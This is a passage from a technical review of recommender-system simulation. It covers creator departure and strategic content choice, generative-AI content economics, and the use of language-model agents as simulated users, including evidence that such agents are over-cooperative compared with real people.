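where $x$ is the creator's exposure. A creator with an exposure of 0.12 stays with a probability of 88%, and one with 0.08 stays with a probability of 12%. This is more realistic, but it makes the assumption of no new arrivals harder to defend. Even creators just above the old threshold now have about a one in eight chance of leaving each period, so a long simulation without entry will eventually lose nearly all of them.

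The same work gives an example of how protecting providers can harm users. One of the example's three creators makes low-quality content that no group of users prefers. A rule that guarantees exposure forces the platform to recommend this creator, which lowers users' immediate utility. The constrained policy would keep such a creator only if doing so raised users' total utility.

In *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024) model users who can leave as well as creators, so departures on one side can trigger departures on the other. They construct cases where the myopic policy loses every user and creator although another policy would have kept them all. They also prove that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best result is NP-hard when both sides can leave, whereas a guarantee of about 37% is available when only creators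 can. However, users in their model leave permanently after a single recommendation below a set quality or a list that is one item short. In one example, two creators each miss the audience threshold by one user and leave. Too few creators remain to fill anyone's list, so everybody else leaves too. A model with more patient users would probably produce fewer collapses.

### Do real providers leave when their audience is small?

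According to the survey *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), models of creator participation generally assume that creators leave if they do not get enough exposure or engagement. Early data fit the general idea. *Crowdsourcing, Attention and Productivity* (2008) found that YouTube contributors who received little attention uploaded less, and many eventually stopped. *Feedback loops of attention in peer production* (2009) studied 30,157 users of the news-sharing site Digg who had submitted at least five stories and then been inactive for three months. Their last stories tended to be less popular than their earlier ones. Neither pattern proves that a lack of attention made people quit, since contributors who are losing interest may also produce worse material. *Persistence and Success in the Attention Economy* (2009) also notes that people keep uploading even though most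 content gets negligible attention.

More recent data suggest that thresholds differ widely between providers. Zhao, Diep and colleagues (2025) tracked 1,923 YouTube streamers who perform as animated characters in *Who Reaps All the Superchats?* More than half stopped within three years. Streamers with more viewers in one month were less likely to stop in the next. However, even with income, paying members and agency included, the fitted model correctly predicted which of two streamers would quit first only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Median income from viewers' paid messages was $127 a month. Independent streamers typically lasted 28 months and those with small agencies 21, perhaps because some independents stream for enjoyment. A simulator that gives every provider the same threshold would miss these differences.

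Experiments provide better evidence about cause, though they measure how much creators upload rather than whether they leave. Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, analysed two experiments that a large Asian short-video platform ran in 2022. In the first, the platform boosted a random half of about 960,000 creators with fewer than 1,000 followers. The boosted creators received 266% more exposure than the others and uploaded 5.87% more videos over two weeks. The response was small, but two weeks may be too short to show the full effect. *Creator-Side Recommender System* notes that creators' activity rises so gradually that a single experiment can rarely detect an increase in the number of active creators.

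In a field experiment on Reddit, Srinivasan (2023) used bots to add AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts. The extra attention led people to post more, but most of the effect came from the first few units of attention. If real providers respond like this, the first user sent to a provider does the most good, and the platform should give a little attention to many providers. A platform that relied on the threshold model would send users to the wrong places, because with a threshold of two, a provider's first user has no effect unless a second follows.

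The threshold model also assumes that when one provider leaves, the others gain its audience and become less likely to leave themselves. This may be wrong when the provider who leaves is a star. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which other creators produced 17–20% less after a star left. Most of the drop came from creators who stayed on the platform but produced less.

Even when small providers do leave, most users may not lose much. In its second experiment, the platform hid half of small creators' videos from 4.5 million randomly chosen viewers for about ten days. Average viewing time rose by 0.33%, but the most active viewers watched less and saw a narrower range of content. Viewers finished 16% of small creators' videos, compared with 36% of other creators' videos. In the simulations by Mladenov and colleagues, providers differ in topic but not in quality, so every departure removes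 a provider that could have been a user's best match. Viewing time is a poor measure of utility, and the experiment hid videos without driving any creators out. Still, a modeller who gives all providers the same quality will probably overstate how much the average user loses when small ones quit.

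## Modelling what providers decide to make

The providers in the previous models could stay or leave, but they never changed what they made. Real creators pick topics, decide how much to post and copy whatever is doing well, and these choices determine what a recommender can offer users a year later. Boutilier and colleagues write that such choices depend on creators' skills, costs, beliefs and attitudes to risk, among other things. If a platform could tell every creator what to make, finding the best mix of content would be like choosing where to build a fixed number of shops so that customers travel the shortest distance. Because creators decide for themselves, the modeller has to specify how they do it. Most modellers either make creators react to feedback, assume that they compete for the largest audience, or let a language model decide.

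### Creators who react to feedback

Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, built a recommender called EcoAgent and a simulated platform to train it on. Each simulated provider has a stock of items, a vector $v_t$ of preferences over ten topics, and a running record of feedback. If users receive $m$ recommendations of the provider's items in a step and get utilities $r_1, \dots, r_m$ from them, the feedback for that step is

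$$p_t = \mu + \eta_1 m + \eta_2 \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is negative, so a provider whom nobody sees becomes less satisfied, while $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set the provider's sensitivity to exposure and to users' reactions. Satisfaction is $S_t = f(p_0 + \dots + p_t)$, where $f$ is a curve that the modeller chooses. The provider then does three things:

- It makes new items in proportion to any rise in satisfaction.
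- It moves its topic preferences to $v_{t+1} = v_t + \delta \sum_i r_i v^{d_i}$, where $v^{d_i}$ marks the topic of the $i$-th recommended item.
- It leaves if satisfaction is below its viability threshold.

Because feedback accumulates, a provider with a large early audience can survive a long period without one.

EcoAgent chooses each recommendation to maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,Q^{u} + \lambda\left[\,Q^{c}_{\text{shown}} - Q^{c}_{\text{not shown}}\,\right],$$

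where $Q^u$ is the user's utility from now on and $Q^c$ is the provider's. The bracket is the "uplift", or how much better off the provider is for being recommended. The recommender never observes both outcomes, so a neural network predicts them from the provider's history. Considering one provider at a time is valid only if those who are passed over don't care who was recommended instead. Creators who imitate their rivals' hits would break this assumption.

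The results depend on the curve $f$. If it is a logarithm, raising a provider's accumulated feedback from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to satisfaction, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.10, so the uplift is largest for providers with little exposure. Zhan and colleagues simulated 50 users and 10 providers for 20 steps, with no newcomers. With a logarithmic curve, giving more weight to uplift kept more providers on the platform. Users lost little when $\lambda$ was 0.6 or less, and at some settings they did slightly better than under a recommender that considered only users. When $\lambda$ was near 1, they were noticeably worse off.

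When $f$ was linear, every provider gained the same from a recommendation, and EcoAgent made no difference. Zhan and colleagues then gave one group of providers a steeper line than another. EcoAgent favoured the group with the steeper line, which raised providers' total satisfaction but left fewer of them on the platform. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the uplift in satisfaction with the uplift in a provider's probability of staying.

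In the Reddit field experiment described earlier, most of the effect on posting came from the first few units of attention, which supports a curve that flattens. The rule about topics has less support. It gives providers feedback only on topics they have already tried and pushes them towards whatever has succeeded so far. *T-RECS* (2021) simulates a rule of this general kind and shows a creator who starts out about equally likely to make an item with any attribute but ends up making items with only a few of those attributes. The paper's index of this narrowing moved in the same direction under every recommender, and moved faster as the run went on.

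In *User-Creator Feature Dynamics in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues prove that polarisation and a loss of diversity are guaranteed in their model, where recommendations change users' tastes and creators adjust their content to be recommended more often. Users and providers also adapt in EcoAgent, but 20 steps may be too few to show the long-run outcome.

### Creators who compete for an audience

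Creators may work out which content would attract the most viewers, given what everyone else is making, instead of reacting to past feedback. Modellers usually predict the outcome by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no creator could attract more viewers by changing only their own.

Suppose seven users like only mainstream videos, three like only niche ones, and two creators must each choose one kind to make. The platform splits each audience equally between the creators who serve it, and users who find nothing they like don't watch. If both creators make mainstream videos, each gets 3.5 viewers. A creator who switched to niche videos would get only 3, so neither switches, and three users have nothing to watch. If one creator made niche videos instead, all ten users would have something to watch.

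In this example, crowding happens whenever more than two thirds of users prefer the mainstream. A third creator would solve the problem, because three mainstream creators would get 2.33 viewers each and one of them would do better by switching to the niche. The platform could also solve it by paying over a sixth more for each niche viewer than for each mainstream viewer.

The outcome also depends on what niche users do when nothing suits them. If they watch mainstream videos instead, two mainstream creators get five viewers each. Two creators will then both make mainstream videos as long as a simple majority of users prefer them, and the niche becomes worthwhile only when a fourth creator joins. Creators therefore have less reason to serve niche users who put up with poor matches. A simulator that measured viewing would record more of it than if these users watched nothing, even though three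 users were watching videos they did not much like.

All this assumes that creators know how many people want each kind of video. If three creators believed that the niche had only two viewers, they would all stay in the mainstream. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a platform may know far more about demand than any creator does, because each creator deals with only a small part of the audience. In *Towards Long-Term User Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the platform reveals some of this information to creators who are only partly rational. In experiments on two real datasets, this improved long-term user welfare more than existing methods of revealing information or re-ranking items for fairness. The paper also tests the approach with several models of creators, so the result depends less on one guess about how creators think.

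Much of the theory extends games like the one above. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work. Hron and colleagues (2022) model creators who compete for traffic by choosing topics, and Jagadeesan and colleagues study how creators specialise at equilibrium. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) look for recommenders that serve welfare when creators are strategic, and an earlier paper by Yao's group examines how strategic creators affect welfare. These models generally assume that all creators produce at the same rate.

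Yao and colleagues do the opposite, fixing each creator's topic and quality and letting creators choose how much to make. If creator $i$ makes $x_i$ items and matches a user's taste with score $w_i$, the creator's share of that user's attention is

$$P_i = \frac{x_i e^{\beta w_i}}{\sum_k x_k e^{\beta w_k}}.$$

A higher $\beta$ means the recommender matches more precisely and explores less. Each creator maximises total attention minus the cost of production. If the cost of each further item never falls, there is exactly one equilibrium.

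Take two creators with match scores of 1 and 0.5, who compete for 100 views from identical users, and let each item cost as much as five views are worth. At equilibrium both creators make $20P(1-P)$ items, where $P$ is the better-matched creator's share of the views:

| Precision $\beta$ | Better match's share of views | Items made in total | Average match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.75 |
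| 2 | 73% | 7.9 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 88% | 4.2 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.7 | 0.99 |

When matching is precise, neither creator gains much by posting more, because the better-matched one gets nearly all the views without posting much and the other gets almost none however much they post. Yao and colleagues prove that with one type of user, greater precision always raises users' satisfaction with their matches and, beyond some point, always lowers total output. They found the same trade-off in simulations, including one based on film ratings, with 1,000 varied users and 200 creators.

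Precision doesn't necessarily harm users in the long run. The satisfaction formula would give the same result if every creator made half as much, so Yao and colleagues add the value of volume separately, as $\lambda$ times the number of items. They argue that users need a continuing supply of new content, which is plausible, but they chose the value of $\lambda$ themselves. In the table, moving from $\beta = 4$ to $\beta = 8$ is an improvement only if an extra item is worth less than about 1.45 perfectly matched views. Some of the lost output may also not be a loss overall, because creators use up resources when they flood a platform to compete for attention.

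Yao and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ for each user and raised their combined measure by over 20% compared with almost exact matching. Their method explores most with users who like many creators about equally, because these users lose least from an imprecise match.

### How much do real creators respond?

The size of this trade-off depends on how strongly creators react to exposure. Yao and colleagues assume in their simulations that the cost of making $x$ items is proportional to $x^{1.5}$. A creator with a small share of the audience keeps producing until the cost of one more item equals the exposure it brings, so output is proportional to the creator's total exposure to the power of $2/3$.

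In the experiment described earlier, a short-video platform gave small creators 266% more exposure, and they uploaded 5.87% more videos. With an exponent of 1.5, the model predicts that they would upload about 137% more. To reproduce the real response, the exponent would have to be about 23. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 8 in the two-creator example would then reduce output by about 11%, instead of the 93% in the table. The response would probably be larger over a longer period than the experiment's two weeks, but a modeller should not assume that it would be twenty times larger.

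Other evidence supports the direction of the effect. Yao and colleagues cite a field experiment by Zeng and colleagues (2024) on a video-sharing network, where recommending popular content increased viewing but could reduce production. They also report that groups of creators on Instagram post more often when they receive more traffic, and that directing more traffic to popular creators often makes less prominent ones less active. Several members of Yao's team work at Meta, which owns Instagram, and a non-disclosure agreement covers the details, so outsiders cannot check how large the Instagram effects are.

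Some platforms already use exposure to encourage creators. The system in *Creator-Side Recommender System* runs on a platform with over 4 million uploads a day and selects 200 users to see each new item. Its main creator-side metric is the number of creators active each day.

All these results concern how much creators produce. There is much less evidence on whether they change topic in response to feedback, as in EcoAgent, or crowd into the mainstream, as in the ten-user example. A platform could test this by boosting creators' videos on one randomly chosen topic and recording what they make over the following months. Until someone publishes such a result, a modeller can run the simulation once with fixed topics and once with topics that adapt, and trust only the conclusions that hold in both.

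### Creators played by language models

A language model can base a simulated creator's decisions on the creator's history, current trends and recent results together, without the modeller writing a formula for each. CreAgent (Lin et al., 2025) uses language models to simulate creators on a platform like YouTube, together with users, so that developers can test a recommender's long-term effects on both. *Beyond Static Testbeds* presents a simulated marketplace where language models play merchants who reply to users, and where likes, reviews and purchases change an item's attributes. The simulation reproduces brand loyalty and the tendency of popular items to become more popular. Both results are encouraging, but simple rules can also make popular items more popular, so that result is weak evidence that the merchants decide as real ones do.

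*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model more narrowly. In its simulated platform, GPT-4 writes a three-day plan for each participating creator, based on the creator's profile, current trends and recent performance. The plan sets each day's category, theme, hashtags, caption and prompt to viewers, such as "follow", and sometimes a time for a live stream. Other creators follow a fixed template designed for discovery on the first day, interaction on the second and income on the third. Real creators already use AI tools for ideas and scripts, so using a language model to simulate such a tool is easier to defend than using one to simulate the creators themselves.

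Zhang and colleagues varied the share of creators with GPT-4 plans from 0% to 100% and ran each condition three times. The averages were:

| Planner | Watch time (seconds) | Inequality of views (Gini) | Gift income | Inequality of gifts (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 9.68 | 0.953 | 5,491 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4 | 9.67 | 0.942 | 5,690 | 0.584 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all creators get the same amount and close to 1 when one creator gets nearly everything. Income from viewers' gifts was 3.6% higher with GPT-4, but the difference of 199 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs under either planner (353 and 484). Gifts were spread more equally as more creators adopted GPT-4, and early adopters had no stable advantage. Zhang and colleagues report these results for all creators together, so we can't tell whether adopters gained at the expense of the others.

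The comparison also favours GPT-4, because the template ignores trends and past performance. A one-line rule such as "post in the category that is rising fastest" might have done as well, and would be a better baseline for measuring what the language model adds.

Watch time may have stayed the same because of how the simulator matches videos to viewers. According to the paper's appendix, the simulator compares a viewer's interests with part of a vector of random numbers, which it generates from the video's keywords and the creator's identity. A viewer who has learned to like cooking therefore has no systematic tendency to watch cooking videos for longer. Even with exact information about what viewers wanted, a planner would have had little chance of raising watch time by choosing better topics. Anyone who wants to study what creators make should first check that the simulated users respond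 to what the videos are about.

### When making content costs almost nothing

Generative AI also changes the cost of production, which the models above treat as fixed. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models creators who can make one item each. They can make it by hand at a cost $c$, in which case it matches their own taste, or get a random item from an AI model for nothing. The AI produces some kinds of content too often and others too rarely. An item of type $x$ earns its creator

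$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of consumers who want that type, $q(x)$ is the density of content that serves them, $\gamma$ is the platform's share of revenue and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Scarce types therefore earn more.

Suppose the audience consists of two equal halves with different tastes, and the AI makes 90% of its items for the first half. With $\alpha = 1/2$, Chaimanowong's formulas give the following results:

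| Cost of making an item by hand, as a share of its income before AI | Generated share of content | Content for the second half | Loss of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 14% | 8% |
| 20% | 68% | 39% | 0.6% |

Chaimanowong's own examples all use the first row's assumption that creators only just broke even before AI arrived, so they switch easily. If their costs were a fifth of their income, many would keep working by hand for the neglected half, and engagement would hardly fall. The harm cheap content does in this model therefore depends heavily on profit margins, which a modeller could estimate with a survey of creators.

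The harm can grow if developers train the next AI model on the platform's content. Chaimanowong simulates this for ten periods, with consumers' tastes clustered around −2 and +2 on a line. In each period, a new model learns from everything creators posted in the previous period. The first model imitates human work well, but small errors accumulate from one model to the next, and by the tenth period most content is near 0, where there is almost no demand. The platform's revenue is then 0.705, compared with a maximum of 0.9.

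As a remedy, Chaimanowong proposes that the platform pay a bonus for every item whose revenue exceeds a threshold. Scarce items earn the most, so the bonus encourages people to make by hand what the AI rarely generates. The platform doesn't need to detect which items are generated. With the best of the three schemes tested, revenue in the tenth period was 0.876, and the platform's total profit over the ten periods was about 8% higher than without bonuses. However, the simulation gives the platform 90% of revenue, whereas Chaimanowong puts the typical share at 30–45%, and a platform with a smaller share has less to gain from paying bonuses.

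The collapse also depends on creators posting whatever the AI generates, and on developers discarding all older human work before each round of training. It would be slower if creators rejected items that nobody wanted, or if developers kept the original data. The simulation shows how variety could disappear, but we can't use it to estimate how quickly this would happen on a real platform.

Creators who can't or won't use AI may do better or worse than before, depending on whom they serve. In the first row of the table, a person who makes videos by hand for the first half of the audience earns 24% less per video than before AI, while one who serves the second half earns 87% more. Chaimanowong cites a study by Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) of the art-sharing site Pixiv, which found that creators who did not adopt generative AI lost the most viewer attention. This fits the model if most of them made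 the kinds of pictures that AI produces in bulk. Researchers could test that explanation by comparing non-adopters whose styles AI often produces with those whose styles it rarely does.

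## Using language models as simulated users

The simulated users in the earlier sections follow formulas that treat an item only as a point in a taste space or a member of a category, so they can't detect that a title is misleading or that five videos make the same joke. A large language model (LLM) playing the user can process an item's description and respond to it in words. Researchers usually call such a simulated user an agent, which Lin and colleagues define as something that repeatedly observes, reasons, acts and updates its stored state.

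### From a rating history to a decision

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*, describe Agent4Rec, an early design with 1,000 agents that ran on GPT-3.5. With film data, it works like this:

1. Profile: The simulator takes a real person's ratings from the public MovieLens dataset and calculates how many films they rated, how far their ratings were from the average, and how many genres they covered. ChatGPT also summarises the person's tastes from 25 of the films.
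2. Page: The recommender picks four films, and the agent receives a short description of each.
3. Memory: The simulator retrieves relevant records of what the agent saw, watched and rated earlier, along with notes on how satisfied and tired it was.
4. Reasoning and action: The model works out which films fit the profile, watches and rates some of them, and then either asks for another page or leaves.
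5. Reflection: After a set number of actions, the model reviews these records and writes a new note on the user's satisfaction and fatigue.

When an agent leaves, the simulator asks it to rate the recommender from 1 to 10 and explain why.

In RecAgent, another early design, agents can also search for films, chat with friends and post opinions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents*, based its memory on the human kind. The simulator compresses each event into a sentence and keeps it in short-term memory, and events that recur often enough move to long-term memory. The chance of forgetting a long-term memory is proportional to

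$$g = 1 - \frac{s+r}{2}\,\max(r^{\beta}, \delta),$$

where $s$ is the memory's importance and $r$ its recency, both between 0 and 1. Take an important but old memory with $s = 0.8$ and $r = 0.2$, and let $\beta$ be 2. Then $g$ is 0.95 if $\delta$ is 0.1 and 0.75 if $\delta$ is 0.5. How long a bad recommendation affects an agent therefore still depends on numbers that the modeller picked, just as it did in the model of tempting and wholesome items.

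### Do the agents know what people like?

Zhang and colleagues gave each agent 20 films and asked it to identify those the real person had rated. When the person had rated 10 of the 20, the agents found three quarters of them, with an overall accuracy of 69%. When the person had rated only 2, accuracy was 62%, although an agent that rejected every film would have scored 90%. These figures imply that agents picked about 11 films in the first case and 9 in the second. Some of the extra picks may be reasonable, since people would enjoy many films they haven't seen. But if agents pick almost as many films from a poor list as from a good one, simulations that use them will hide much of the harm a bad recommendation policy does.

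A comparison of recommenders revealed a similar problem. As one would expect, average satisfaction rose from 2.93 with random films to 3.85 with the best-rated algorithm, and the share of films watched rose from 31% to 50%. Yet agents left after an average of 2.99 pages with the random recommender and 3.02 with the best-rated one. The simulator ended every session after five pages, which limits the possible difference, but these agents' decisions to leave barely depended on what they were shown.

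Wang and colleagues tested whether RecAgent could pick out the films that 20 MovieLens users had watched from a mix that included other films. It picked the right films 68% more often than the best older method and 8% less often than people who did the same task. MovieLens is anonymous, so these people were presumably strangers guessing from someone else's history, and matching them is a lower standard than matching the users themselves.

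Some of the agents' success may also come from information about the films in the language model's training data. Agent4Rec keeps only films whose genre the model can identify from the title, and the training data may include reviews of those films, or even the public ratings used in the test. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents hardly ever give one or two stars, and suggest that the model's prior information about bad films leads the agents to avoid them. Real people often discover that a film is bad by watching it. Such disappointments destroyed trust in the simulated film shop, so agents that avoid them will make a recommender look safer than it is. A fairer test would use items released after the model's training ended, as every new video on a platform is.

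### Price, prompts and reasons

Wang and colleagues paid about $0.25 per round for ten agents. At that rate, simulating 10,000 users every day for a year would cost about $91,000, and comparing two policies with five runs each would cost ten times as much. Smaller open models run on the modeller's own hardware have made large simulations more affordable, but evaluating the softmax formula still costs almost nothing by comparison. Longer runs may also be less realistic. Human judges rated how believable the agents' chats and posts were, and most scores were above 4 out of 5 at first, but all were below 4 after 15 rounds.

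Results can also depend on the wording of the prompt and the model used. Wang and colleagues warn that ChatGPT and GPT-4 may need different prompts. A modeller who switches to a newer model during a project may therefore unintentionally change the simulated population.

The agents' explanations are useful for finding faults. One Agent4Rec agent gave its recommender 6 out of 10 and complained that it suggested popular classics to someone who liked obscure films. However, the same model generates the explanation as more text, which may not describe what produced the choice. In a formula, a modeller can change the coefficient for boredom and observe the effect, but a language model has no such coefficient. *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* proposes a compromise in which the language model analyses the items and explicit rules represent the user's preferences.

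### A closed-loop test of narrowing

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) makes the largest use of such agents among the studies considered here. It examines whether a new type of recommender, the generative recommender, narrows what people see. Traditional recommenders score every item and show those with the highest scores. A generative recommender gives each item a code with several parts, from coarse to fine, and recommends an item by generating its code one part at a time.

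The study compares two traditional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. It bases its agents on real Amazon customers, 4,905 who bought office products and 19,412 who bought toys. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender shows every agent five items, the agent picks one, and the recommender retrains on all the picks. The four recommenders together produce about 1.5 million simulated choices. The customers had bought 9 to 11 items on average, so the 15 simulated picks more than double the length of a typical purchase history.

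The main measures are:

- Category entropy, the variety within one user's list. It is zero if all five items belong to one category and 1.61 if each belongs to a different one.
- Overlap between users, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items on them. Two lists of five with two items in common have an overlap of 0.25.
- The Gini coefficient, here for how unequally the recommender spreads its recommendations across items.

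| Recommender | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini, toys (first to last cycle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.60 to 0.91 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.90 to 0.92 |

Category entropy fell under almost every recommender, and at first it fell fastest under the two traditional ones. The study concludes that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The office results support this, but the toy results are mixed. With toys, OneRec finished with the most overlap between users, and both generative recommenders concentrated exposure on a few items from the first cycle. Narrowing also occurred within the codes, where the ten most common first parts accounted for 27% of TIGER's office product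 recommendations at the start and 87% at the end.

The agents' rules probably exaggerate how fast the feedback loop causes narrowing. Every agent must take one of the five recommended items in every cycle, so none can decline, leave or buy something it found itself. This is equivalent to setting $\eta$, the probability of following the recommender in the earlier Amazon simulation, to 1. But each agent's profile keeps a summary of the original customer's tastes, which has the opposite effect by limiting how far those tastes can drift. By its own account, the study did not calibrate the agents against real behaviour and ran each setting only once. It presents its results as comparisons between recommenders, not as estimates of real narrowing.

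It also doesn't measure whether narrowing makes anyone worse off. Wang and colleagues did ask about satisfaction in a smaller experiment with 50 RecAgent agents. Replacing recommendations with random films increased variety but lowered the agents' satisfaction, so variety alone is a poor measure of welfare.

### Customers who stay interested

Unlike most tests of simulated users, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) includes data on what real people decided when their own money was at stake. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of these customers, 793 paid.

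Chen took 374 of the conversations, about half with buyers, and stopped each one at up to three points. At each point, a language model received the real conversation so far and the customer's demographic profile, and wrote the customer's next message. A second model classified both the real message and the simulated one on a five-step scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The error is the simulated score minus the real one. Because both messages follow the same conversation and the same model classifies them, differences in context can't explain the error.

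Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Only 21.9% of real messages showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. Real customers wrote that they were busy, while simulated customers asked about the price. For buyers, the average error was close to zero, but the simulated share considering a purchase was still 13 points too high.

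Chen also tried a different language model and a prompt saying the customer might be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The last column below weights the errors by the actual share of buyers among the service's customers, 28%.

| Simulator | Error, non-buyers | Error, buyers | Contrast | Error across all customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
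| Claude, told it may disengage | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 | +0.02 |

Across all customers, the instruction removed nearly all of the error, but it barely changed the contrast between buyers and non-buyers. Chen's conclusion that prompting cannot fix the problem is too strong, because the contrast could not be zero without information that the simulator lacks. Real customers know how much they want the service, while the simulator has only the conversation and the profile. Even if it predicted the average reply perfectly, it would make future non-buyers seem too keen and future buyers not keen enough.

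A stronger finding, because it doesn't depend on knowing who will buy, is that simulated customers responded more favorably to sales pitches than real ones did. After a pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering a purchase, compared with 45% of real customers. After a neutral question, the figures were 5% and 4%. A company that used these simulated customers to choose a sales strategy would therefore overrate pitching. A recommender trained on simulated users with the same fault might learn to push harder, but nobody has shown this for feeds, where users scroll past items and don't have to answer a salesperson.

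Chen compared messages only at points where the real customer had replied, so the simulator could not end the conversation by not replying. The experiment therefore does not measure walking away, despite the paper's title.

### Too polite to be difficult

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar over-cooperation in customer service. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers with the same AI service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer details that people left out, which made the agent's job easier.

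The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 on an index of similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. Models with more general ability were not reliably better at playing customers. In a small trial, a prompt based on these findings made some habits more humanlike but lowered one model's overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

The people in this study were acting out goals that the researchers gave them, so they had little reason to lose interest, and the comparison is better evidence about how users converse than about when they quit. Zhou and colleagues also asked for ratings after each conversation, which bear directly on welfare. GPT-5.1 rated the overall experience higher than people did, by 18% of the scale. If a modeller treats agents' ratings as utility, which would be a natural use of the interviews in Agent4Rec, the welfare estimate will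 include this leniency.

### How missing exits distort welfare

Suppose a feed is worth 3 a week to a user for ten weeks and 0.2 a week after that, while the user's alternatives are worth 1 a week. A real user might leave after two bad weeks. Over a year, this user gets 30 from the good weeks, 0.4 from the bad ones and 40 from the alternatives, or 70.4 in total. A simulated user who never leaves gets only 38.4. The simulation overstates use of the platform and understates the user's welfare, because leaving is the user's main protection against a bad policy and the simulated user never does it.

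The error changes direction if utility comes from the agent's own ratings and a bias toward politeness keeps those ratings at 1.5 or above. The declining feed's total is then 93. A steady feed worth 1.6 a week totals 83.2, so it is better than the declining feed in reality but scores lower in the simulation.

Simulated users who never leave also keep providers on the platform that would otherwise have left. If 3% of viewers leave each week, a provider that starts with 100 viewers and needs at least 80 to stay will fall below that number after eight weeks. If no viewers leave, the provider stays, so a simulation of long-run welfare will show more providers than the real platform would have.

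### Training agents on real behaviour

LLM-based users are easiest to defend when they are trained on records of what people did. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trains an open 8-billion-parameter model on two tasks. In the first, the model predicts which page will follow an action, such as clicking on a product. In the second, it starts from a real person's action and generates three plausible alternatives. The training system finds out where each alternative would have led, and the model explains why the person's action was better. The model then learns to produce both the explanation and the action. The actions are real, but the explanations are the model's guesses about the person's motives.

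On records of real online shopping, the trained agents were much closer to people than the two early designs:

| | Pages per session | Error in purchase rate (percentage points) | Next action exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.3 | – | – |
| RecAgent | 3.5 | 16.3 | 23% |
| Agent4Rec | 4.0 | 12.1 | 23% |
| AlignUSER | 5.1 | 2.5 | 51% |

The early agents here left too soon, whereas the simulated customers in the sales chats stayed too interested. So a modeller can't fix the problem by making every agent a little less patient.

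Bougie and colleagues also used 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform. Of the simulators they compared, an extended version of AlignUSER best matched how many pages real users visited under each policy. This is encouraging evidence for comparing policies, but page visits measure engagement, and a user may visit more pages because the first ones were bad. In the film test where 2 of the 20 options were correct, AlignUSER's published figures imply that it still picked about 7. Its shopping sessions last a few dozen steps at most, and Bougie and colleagues warn that it may do badly in situations that are rare in the training data. A new policy run for years could create many such situations.

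Fine-tuning does not always help. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned for role-play or human-like behaviour. These scored between 47 and 67 on the similarity index, below the best general models. AlignUSER was trained on the same kind of shopping sessions that it was tested on, which probably explains much of the difference between its results and theirs. *UserArena*, a 2026 benchmark, tests simulated users on longer shopping tasks.

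It is harder to learn when users leave than what they click, because each user leaves for good at most once and the log seldom records why. Chen suggests a separate model of willingness that limits the simulated customer's cooperation. In a recommender simulation, the language model could choose among items while an exit rule fitted to real departures determines who comes back. Before trusting an agent to decide whether to leave, a modeller can show it random items for several simulated weeks and check whether it leaves sooner than when shown good ones.

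## Running the feedback loop and testing whether the result holds

Once a modeller has rules for users, providers and the policy, running the simulation may take only minutes. Checking whether the result depends on some incidental choice takes much longer. The best-documented example of such dependence is a simulation by Chaney and colleagues. When another team rebuilt it from the published description, in the replication mentioned earlier, a one-line difference reversed the conclusion.

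### One simulation from start to finish

Chaney and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a recommender trains on choices that its own earlier recommendations influenced. Their simulated platform has no providers, but ten new items appear at every step. It has 100 users with fixed tastes. User $u$ would get a utility of $V_{ui}$ from item $i$, but knows only part of it in advance:

$$V_{ui} = P_{ui} + Q_{ui}, \qquad P_{ui} = k_{ui}V_{ui}.$$

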